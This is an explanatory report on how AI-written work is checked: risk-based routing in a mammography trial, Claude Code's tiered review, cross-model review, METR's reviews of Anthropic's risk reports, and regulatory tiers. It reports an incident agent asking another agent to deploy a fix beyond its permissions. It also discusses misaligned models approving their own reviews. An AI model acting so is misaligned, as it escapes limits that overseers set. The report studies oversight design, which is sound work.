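Checking 20 claims per report is far more informative about many reports together than about any one of them. If the shop does this for 100 reports and 2% of claims are wrong, it should find about 40 errors in 2,000 checks and can put the true rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. It would then know quite precisely how reliable its reports are on average, but not which of the reports that passed contain errors.

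### A randomised trial of routing by risk

The best real-world evidence for giving only some outputs a second check comes from breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether screening programs could use an AI score to choose which mammograms need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. If the program failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it.

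Whether screening had missed a cancer became clear only later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report how many women were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings or within two years of their last one. The rate of these interval cancers was the trial's main outcome. The counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

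| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but that could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It shows that the procedure with fewer readings was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

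The increase in cancers found at screening is more certain but harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected during that time without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from routing. The program marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists could see the scores while they read. So AI had also checked the 93% of scans that had a single human reader. The radiologists might have found more cancers because of these marks, rather than because of the choice of which scans to read twice.

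Some of this carries over to other work, and the shop could copy it. The score came from a system separate from the radiologists, so it did not depend on how sure a reader felt. The full check went only to a small group of high-risk cases and, by default, to any case without a score. The trial also supports letting reviewers overrule the score. Radiologists were told to recall women in the highest risk group unless the finding was obviously false, and they still recalled only 39% of them.

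The low-risk route is harder to copy. A radiologist read every scan, however low its score, so the trial provides no evidence for releasing work that no person has seen. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. All but two of the 16 radiologists also had more than five years of screening experience, and most read over 5,000 examinations a year. An employee who glances at AI-written code between other tasks is a much less reliable sole reviewer.

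The trial also tested one version of one program on scans from one manufacturer's machines. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A clinic that updated the program and kept the same cut-off would be using a different routing rule from the trial's.

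Finally, the researchers could find out which scans the system had got wrong. Tissue samples confirmed the cancers, a regional registry recorded them, and many of the missed cancers became apparent from the women's health within two years. Few companies have anything like this for AI-written work. A customer refunded €30 too much has little reason to complain, so the shop may never learn of the error unless it audits refunds that nobody has questioned.

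## How AI work is checked in practice

Software teams already decide how to check AI-written work based on its risk, though they have no equivalent of a cancer registry to reveal the errors they missed. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a model decide how many people must approve each change to the product. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and changes arrive too fast for people to read every line. In Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

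### The route of a change through Claude Code

Each change takes the form of a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before it merges into the main version of the code. A typical one goes through these steps:

| Stage | What happens | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) | External, if the tests expect the right results |
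| | A second agent reads the change in a new session | Fresh-context review |
| On every pull request | Required tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge | External |
| | Claude agents hunt for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding | Claude |
| | A separate pass looks for security problems, and open findings from either review block the merge | Claude |
| | A classifier asks for no, one or two human approvals, and some paths always need a person | Model, then people |
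| Merging | The tests run again on the latest main version with the change applied | External |
| After the merge | Anthropic's employees use the new version first, then users get it in stages | Real use |
| | The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch off a feature or revert the change | Recovery |

The voting step, like the second stage of OSVerify, can only remove suspicions, and it can remove a correct one. For example, if one agent notices that the refund code ignores vouchers, but the voters all read "price" as the price paid, they would discard the only correct finding.

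The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long the change waits for those approvals. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise in either would mean that people were spending the time they saved on repairs.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists the paths that the team reserves for people: billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. These choices are sensible because billing errors cost customers money, a broken updater can stop users from receiving the fix, and a change to the test configuration can switch off checks that would have caught a later mistake.

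The team also had to limit its reviewers. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another problem, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

To improve the reviewer, the team turns every past incident into a test case. It keeps a new prompt, tool or model only if the reviewer's score on those cases goes up. Incidents make good test cases because they are errors that every earlier check missed. But the collection includes only errors that somebody noticed. Repeatedly tuning the reviewer on the same cases can also raise its score without making it better at finding new errors. Testing it on incidents kept out of the tuning would show whether that has happened.

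According to Clinton, the automated reviews Anthropic now uses would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a useful gain, but tests, people and rollback still have to deal with the other two thirds.

### What the revert rate measures

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. Users may therefore have encountered as many bad changes as before, even though each change was safer.

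These results cannot show which layer helped, because the team had no comparison group that worked without one of them. Other changes over the same months could also have lowered the revert rate. Newer models may have written better code, and agents may have split the work into smaller changes, each less likely to break something.

The revert rate also depends on how the team responds to errors. Engineers can deal with a bad change without reverting it, by switching off the faulty feature or quickly repairing it. If the team did this more often in September than in June, the revert rate would fall even if the code were no better. Errors that nobody notices, such as a refund that is €30 too high, don't lead to reverts either.

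Clinton also gives the example of Intercom, a software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled, while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a better outcome measure than the previous one because it is closer to the harm that customers suffer, but it has the same weakness, since many things besides automatic approval can reduce it.

The team could measure what each layer contributes by running all the layers separately on a random sample of changes, even after one of them has raised an objection. In normal operation, the first layer to find a bug gets the credit, although a later one might have found it too. If Claude's review catches 30 bugs and human approvers would have caught 25 of those anyway, removing the review would release only five more bugs. But the approvers would spend more time, and the team's stated aim is to save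 that time.

### The case against Claude reviewing Claude

Paddo's main objection is that the AI reviewers in the account (the bug hunters, the voters and the security pass) are all Claude models. If Claude has a blind spot, five Claude agents may all have it. Paddo's own procedure has most of the same layers, but a model from OpenAI, xAI or Google also reviews a change after Claude does. Claude then checks each of the outside model's findings and throws out the ones it considers false.

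Paddo counted the results of code reviews by a second model in logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026. Of the 597 reviews, 51 covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of those 51, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong.

Some of the bugs would worry a shop owner. One change counted a refund twice if the payment service Stripe timed out, and two outside models independently found this bug. Another change let a user read someone else's files by disguising the slashes in a file path.

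Paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark", and they have several weaknesses:

- Claude decided which findings were real. It may have dismissed correct findings for the same reason it missed the bugs, or accepted wrong ones too readily.
- Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs did not exist when Claude looked.
- One large change supplied 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. It went through round after round, and some of its later bugs may have come from earlier repairs.
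- Claude reviewed at a medium effort setting, and a small model extracted the counts, which paddo only spot-checked.

The result remains when the large change is left out. Among reviews of the other changes, 17 out of at most 39, or at least 44%, involved a serious bug. But all 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, so the evidence amounts to roughly ten cases rather than 51.

Paddo's logs also lack a second Claude review of the same changes, which is the most important comparison because Claude might have found some of the same bugs with more effort or another attempt. Song's controlled comparison did include a second Claude session, which caught far fewer of the missed errors than GPT-5.4 did. Paddo's logs are consistent with that result and add evidence from real bugs, but they can't be used to measure the size of the difference.

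Paddo's experiments on how models write code are better evidence for stable blind spots, because the tests that came with the original repair decided the outcome. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in every run, at every effort setting, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. Every model failed on one change. These examples were selected, and they involve writing code rather than reviewing it, but a model that repeats a mistake so reliably is a poor choice for finding it.

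Clinton takes the opposite view of the bug hunters, arguing that agents with narrow assignments "do not share biases and blindspots" and can catch what others miss. This is partly right, since an agent assigned to look only at payments might think of vouchers when a general reviewer would not. But agents built on the same model still share its knowledge and misreadings, so Clinton's claim is too strong unless Anthropic has measured how often they miss the same bugs.

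### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

Wang's account contains a good reply to paddo, which is that nobody at Anthropic relies on Claude's approval alone. A failing test blocks the merge whichever model reviewed the change, people approve the riskier changes, and the team can quickly undo faulty changes that get merged. These checks can catch errors that Claude agents share, so the lack of a second model matters less than it would if AI review were the final check. Clinton adds that Anthropic also runs conventional security scanners, which follow fixed rules.

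The reply is stronger for some errors than for others. A crash will probably fail a test, annoy the employees who use the new version first, and lead to a quick revert. A bug that refunds the list price instead of the price paid would pass tests that check for the list price, and an early user who receives €30 too much may not report it. The human approver may not notice the bug either, especially in a large product. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

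Rollback can limit the harm from an error only once someone notices it. If the shop makes 40 voucher refunds a day and each is €30 too high, it loses €1,200 a day. Reverting the code after two days limits the loss to €2,400, but after two months the shop has lost about €72,000 and is unlikely to recover much of it. Releasing the code to 5% of customers first would cut the daily loss to €60, but would also leave only two wrong refunds a day for anyone to notice. If private files leak, rollback can prevent further copying but cannot retrieve files already copied.

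A second model is therefore most useful for silent or irreversible errors, where the other layers are weakest, and it doesn't have to replace any of them. One flaw in Paddo's arrangement is that the model that missed a bug can dismiss another model's report of it. This is easy to fix. The outside reviewer could submit a failing test with each serious finding, and a person could look at any finding that Claude still rejects.

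### When a change lands in the wrong tier

The classifier may be the most important step in the Claude Code review process, because it determines whether any person looks at a change. If it places a risky change in the lowest risk tier, the change still goes through the tests and the Claude reviews, but it skips human review, which is the check least like the others.

Other companies can now set up similar tiers. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in late November. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents the part that controls who must approve a change. The owner writes a policy file with rules for how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and whether Claude may approve them. A rule can depend on facts such as the number of lines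 changed, or on a classifier's estimate of how risky the change is. When several rules apply, the strictest one counts.

The tool reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules it is checked against. But once someone merges a looser policy, it applies to every later change, so the policy file belongs in the strictest tier.

A change can also get less review than the owner intended even if the classifier is right. Anthropic's documentation describes several ways this can happen:

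- The author can count as the one person a rule requires, so nobody else has to look.
- If a rule requires no people and a bot wrote the change, it can merge without any person having seen it.
- GitHub may accept Claude's approval as the one approval that its own rules demand.
- A rule that lets Claude approve does not start a review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

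An accurate classifier can still be dangerous if it tends to misjudge the same changes that the producer got wrong. Suppose that 100 risky changes have passed the automated checks and 10 of them still contain a serious error. The classifier correctly sends 95 to human approvers, who catch nine out of ten errors in the changes they see, and lets the other five through without human review. If those five are as likely to contain errors as the rest, about 1.5 errors get through in total. If four of the five are faulty, 4.6 errors get through, about three times as many, although the classifier is right 95% of the time in both cases.

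Such a coincidence is plausible when the classifier and the producer are the same model. The refund change is a few lines long, passes six tests, and is described as paying back the price of the item. A model that sees nothing wrong with that description has little reason to call the change risky. Fixed rules based on file paths give some protection, because they send every change to billing code to a human reader, however harmless it looks. They don't help if the faulty calculation is in a shared file that billing code uses.

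Clinton describes a case in which a fixed boundary did help. An AI agent that investigates incidents had permission to read logs and write reports but not to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, on its own initiative, to deploy the fix. The request reached a human review gate, which stopped it. Clinton's lesson was to base boundaries on what an agent can access, including other agents, instead of on its instructions or on beliefs about its abilities.

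### Auditing the lowest tier

Random audits can reveal changes assigned to the wrong risk tier if the audits include the lowest tier. The auditor samples changes that merged without human approval and assigns each one a tier before seeing the tier the classifier chose. Comparing the two shows how often the classifier underrates risk. The auditor then checks each change for errors, which shows how many a human approver would have caught.

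Serious misplacements may be rare, so a purely random audit can be slow to find them. If one in 500 changes in the lowest tier belongs in the highest, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including such a change. The auditor would need to sample about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Clinton says that people at Anthropic review a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. This uses their time better, but if the weights come from the classifier's own risk rating, the changes it has underrated most will be the least likely to be reviewed.

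The weights should come from something else, such as whether the changed code ever handles payments, or a risk rating from another developer's model. Suppose the auditors check 20% of the lowest-tier changes that touch payments and 1% of the rest. They find four misplaced changes in the first group and one in the second. Each find in the first group stands for five changes and the find in the second stands for 100, so the estimated total is:

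4/0.20 + 1/0.01 = 20 + 100 = 120 misplaced changes

That estimate is very rough because most of it comes from a single find. But it shows that most of the misplaced changes may lie outside the obviously risky payment code. The team would never learn this by checking only that code.

The classifier is easier to test before its decisions take effect. Claude Approvals has an "observe mode", which shows the decisions the policy would produce without enforcing them. While people still review everything, the owner can count the errors they find in changes that the policy would have released without human review. Clinton's team similarly limits new AI reviewers to posting comments until the team trusts them. The team also tries to get malicious changes past these reviewers. A few risky changes that look trivial would be a good test for the classifier.

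Without such tests, a failure can last a long time. Anthropic uses other classifiers to limit chemical and biological risks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that one of them had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier.

### How common self-review is

Many companies have AI agents check their own code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*).

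In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% said yes to both, so their companies use self-review in addition to human review. The survey therefore doesn't show that nearly half of companies release AI code after self-review alone.

But the human reviews may be shallow. When asked how well they understand such code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone in the second group who approved the refund code would have added almost nothing to the agent's own check. Also, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, so people, like the classifier, have trouble deciding what needs review.

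The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and profits if companies conclude that an agent should not review its own code. The 47% includes both agents that reread their work in the same conversation and agents that start a new session to do so. The figure is fair evidence that self-review is common, but a difference of a few points in either direction would mean nothing.

The survey's most worrying finding is that only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production, while 30% track how many AI tokens they use. A company that doesn't count escaped defects can't tell whether a second reviewer is worth its price or whether its lowest tier is safe. CodeRabbit itself releases most low-risk changes without human review, but it counts the defects that each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person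 reviews that engineer's changes until their record improves.

### Review by an outside organisation

Whether a company's AI models could cause a catastrophe is too important a question for the company to check by itself. Anthropic's August 2026 report on such risks rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

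Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve. The report also lists code reviews among the measures that block harmful actions inside the company. If Claude does most of those reviews, a model trying to insert harmful code might face reviewers with the same aim. Paddo's objection is stronger here than for ordinary bugs.

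METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

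The different reasons for the shared conclusion matter more than the conclusion itself. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, the conclusion may survive the next model, but if it is low because capabilities are limited, every more capable model weakens the conclusion. Capabilities were growing quickly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

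METR's assessment also changed because its reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with the same skills and freedom to criticise who saw only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring.

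METR had reached a similar split verdict before. In its review of the February report's section on AI that automates research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would therefore have passed the report. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

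### How independent the outsiders are

METR's incentives differ from Anthropic's, but the October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could have missed anything the report left out or got wrong. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. For an assessment published in November, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They conducted about 15 staff interviews and examined internal data. METR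 took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

With the fuller access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

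Outside readers cannot repeat most of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore gets a second opinion based on better evidence than it can see, but has to trust METR's reading of that evidence. METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

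Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

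The last point is the most serious because METR needs Anthropic's data, though not its money, and the fear of losing access could soften a verdict just as the fear of losing a client can. METR's published criticism suggests that this fear has not silenced it, but nobody outside can tell what it might have written with guaranteed access. The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully after someone other than the plants assigned and paid them. An equivalent here would be an evaluator that Anthropic neither chose nor could dismiss.

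## Rules that tie independence to risk

Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator and decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. Standards bodies and regulators try to settle such matters in advance by sorting systems into risk tiers. A higher tier usually requires more checking, sometimes by people less involved in the work. Aircraft engineers have used risk tiers for decades, and lawmakers are now applying them to AI.

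### Aircraft, factories and cars

Developers of software for civil aircraft usually follow DO-178C, a standard with five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The standard isn't a law, but regulators accept it as a way to comply with the law. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the EU aviation regulator's notice on the subject, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the level of its software. The applicant must meet some of these objectives "with independence", which the engineering software company Ansys explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Published counts differ slightly, but the usual ones are:

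| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Going from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives but raises the number that need independent checks by 12, so it mainly changes who does the checking. At Levels C and D, the only objectives that need independent checks concern quality assurance (whether the team followed its own process), so engineers may verify code they wrote themselves.

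Where the standard requires independence, the person who writes tests from the detailed requirements should not be the person who wrote the code from them. This rule closely fits the refund case, where the agent wrote both. A separate tester who started from "the price of the item" might still have expected a refund of €100, however. Levels A and B also call for an independent review of the requirements.

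IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, has four levels, based on how much the plant relies on the system to reduce risk. The assessor must be at least an independent person at level 1 and an independent organisation at level 4. Levels 2 and 3 each allow two options, which at level 3 are a separate department or a separate organisation. The stricter option suits designs that are complex, novel or unlike anything the team has built before. The choice of assessor therefore depends on how likely a mistake is as well as how much harm it could do.

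Carmakers use ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. At the second-highest rating, someone from outside the team must do the final safety assessment. At the highest rating, the assessor must also be independent of the department that built the system in management, resources and authority over the release.

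The most detailed definition of independence is associated with IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware. The National Academies describe three kinds of independence. Technically independent reviewers form their own understanding of the problem, managerially independent ones decide for themselves what to examine, and financially independent ones have a budget that the developers cannot cut. Only technical independence directly concerns what a reviewer is likely to miss. In the current edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025), the requirements vary with the system's integrity level, which reflects how bad the consequences of an error could be and how likely they are. Earlier editions recommended all three kinds of independence for the highest level.

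### Government agencies and banks

OMB, the White House budget office, set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety, or access to housing or credit. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

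The memorandum requires an independent review of the impact assessment by someone inside the agency who took no part in the development. The reviewer's comments on concerns or gaps go to the official who accepts the risk, but the reviewer has no veto. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight of the system in use, but the overseer doesn't have to be independent.

An agency can avoid some or all of these requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. OMB lists categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular use is not.

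Government Executive (2026) reports that agencies listed 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs, including one that summarises clinical data. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) reports a further 110 uses that fell in categories presumed to be high-impact but that agencies judged not to be. That is about a fifth of the uses in those categories, or more if some of the 445 came from outside them. Many of these judgements may be right, since AI can play a minor part in an important decision. But each agency judges the systems it wants to use, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that leaving so much to each agency makes it harder to apply the rules consistently.

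Canada's federal departments score automated decision systems by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, as described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score puts a system at one of four impact levels, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review from level 2 upward. Suitable reviewers include qualified experts from government, universities, non-profits and contractors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires at least one such expert at levels 2 and 3 and at least two at level 4. From level 3, a person must also make the final decision.

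A small difference in score can still decide whether a project needs peer review. Level 1 ends at 25% of the maximum risk score, and a department with enough mitigation measures gets a 15% reduction in its score. A project that scores 28% would drop to about 24% and no longer need review. The measures may well make the system safer, but the department reports them itself, and the reduction removes the outside reviewer who might have noticed if they didn't work.

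The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* for US banks on April 17, 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. Under the new guidance, how closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get it changed. The regulators say the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the structure of the bank's risk department.

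They also ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, because one problem could affect several models at once. This is close to asking banks to consider whether the models' errors are correlated. However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and a bank faces no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. KPMG notes that the regulators plan to request information about both kinds of AI.

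In January 2025, the US FDA proposed draft guidance on AI-derived evidence about drugs. It bases a model's risk on how much a decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how harmful a wrong decision would be. If a model alone decides which patients can go home after taking a drug that sometimes has life-threatening side effects, both factors are high, so the developer needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. If a camera system checks how full each vial is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, the decision relies less on the model and the risk is lower. A good external check therefore reduces the evidence the developer needs about the model itself, which is a sensible feature that most tier systems lack.

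### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk, those for listed uses such as hiring, credit assessment, education and policing, and those that serve as safety components in products such as machinery.

The Act's clearest requirement for a second reviewer applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces an explanatory passage under which both people can come from the same organisation and one can be the system's operator.

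If two people check the same false match, their errors are unlikely to be independent. The system chose the match because the two faces look alike, so nearly every false match they see will be hard to recognize as false. This is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described, with look-alike faces as the difficult inputs. Separate confirmation stops the second person from simply following the first, but another kind of evidence, such as a document or a record of where the matched person was that day, could help more.

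The Act has separate rules for checking a system before anyone uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July. Developers assess their own systems for all the listed uses except biometrics. A developer of a biometric system can do the same if it has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in products follows the rules for the product, and manufacturers don't need an outside assessor merely because they have added a high-risk AI component.

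The Act therefore often doesn't require an independent assessment of a "high-risk" system. A developer can self-assess software that rejects job applicants, although a biased system could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. The developer also makes the initial decision about whether its system is exempt from the high-risk group, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. It must still register any listed system it considers exempt, so regulators can at least find those systems.

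None of these duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment moved the date for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will supervise the assessments. It also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss.

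### Audits of AI developers

Some newer schemes apply to the developer as a whole. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

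An auditor from another organisation is not fully independent if the company being audited picks and pays it. The same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat. The auditor also needs to see internal evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic showed.

### What the tiers leave out

| Rule | What sets the tier | Extra checking in higher tiers | Who counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Worst effect of a failure | More objectives, and more of them with independence | Someone who did not produce the item |
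| IEC 61508 (industrial safety) | Reliance on the system to reduce risk | A more distant assessor | A person, department or organisation, by level |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Severity, exposure and controllability | A more distant assessor | Someone outside the team, then outside the department's control |
| IEEE 1012 (systems and software) | Consequence and likelihood | More verification tasks | Technically, managerially and financially separate reviewers |
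| M-25-21 (US agencies) | Whether AI is a principal basis for a weighty decision | Tests, impact assessment, monitoring | Someone in the agency who took no part in development |
| Canada's Directive | Questionnaire score | Peer review from level 2, human decision from level 3 | Qualified outside experts, including ones in government |
| US bank guidance | Exposure and purpose | More rigorous validation | People independent enough to stay objective |
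| FDA draft (drugs) | Reliance on the model and harm of a wrong decision | Stronger evidence of reliability | Not defined by tier |
| EU AI Act | Use or product type | Human oversight, two people for some biometrics | Notified body for some systems, self-assessment for most listed uses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Size and type of developer | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside auditor |
| White House commitments | Participating company | Outside auditor, internal safety team | Outside auditor |

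Most of these tiers are based on how much harm an error could do, and seldom on how hard the output is to check, so reviewers can end up spending time where it prevents fewer errors. Suppose the shop's rule requires a person to spend an hour on every change that affects payments, and 10% of such changes contain an error. For a change to the refund calculation, a replay against the bank's records catches 95% of errors, and the person then catches half of the rest. That hour lowers the chance of an uncaught error from 0.5% to 0.25%. For a rewrite of the refund policy, which no script can test, a first reader might catch 60% of errors and a second reader half of the rest. The second reader's hour lowers the chance from 4% to 2%, preventing eight times as many errors as the hour spent on the calculation, though a rule based only on harm would give both hours the same priority.

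The FDA's draft partly avoids this problem by taking other evidence into account, and IEC 61508 partly avoids it by calling for a more independent assessor when the design is new or complex. Neither relaxes its requirements when a test has a high measured catch rate, so a team with an excellent test may still need a review that adds little.

Shared errors get even less attention. Most definitions of independence depend on who employs the reviewer or what the reviewer did earlier in the project. These facts affect whether a reviewer feels free to object, but they are a poor guide to whether the reviewer will notice the error. Two people in separate companies can miss the same error because they learned the same mistaken method from the same textbook, and two colleagues can miss different errors because their training differed. The main exception is the bank regulators' warning about common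 assumptions and data, but it applies to the models a bank uses, not the people who check them.

### Whether a second AI model counts

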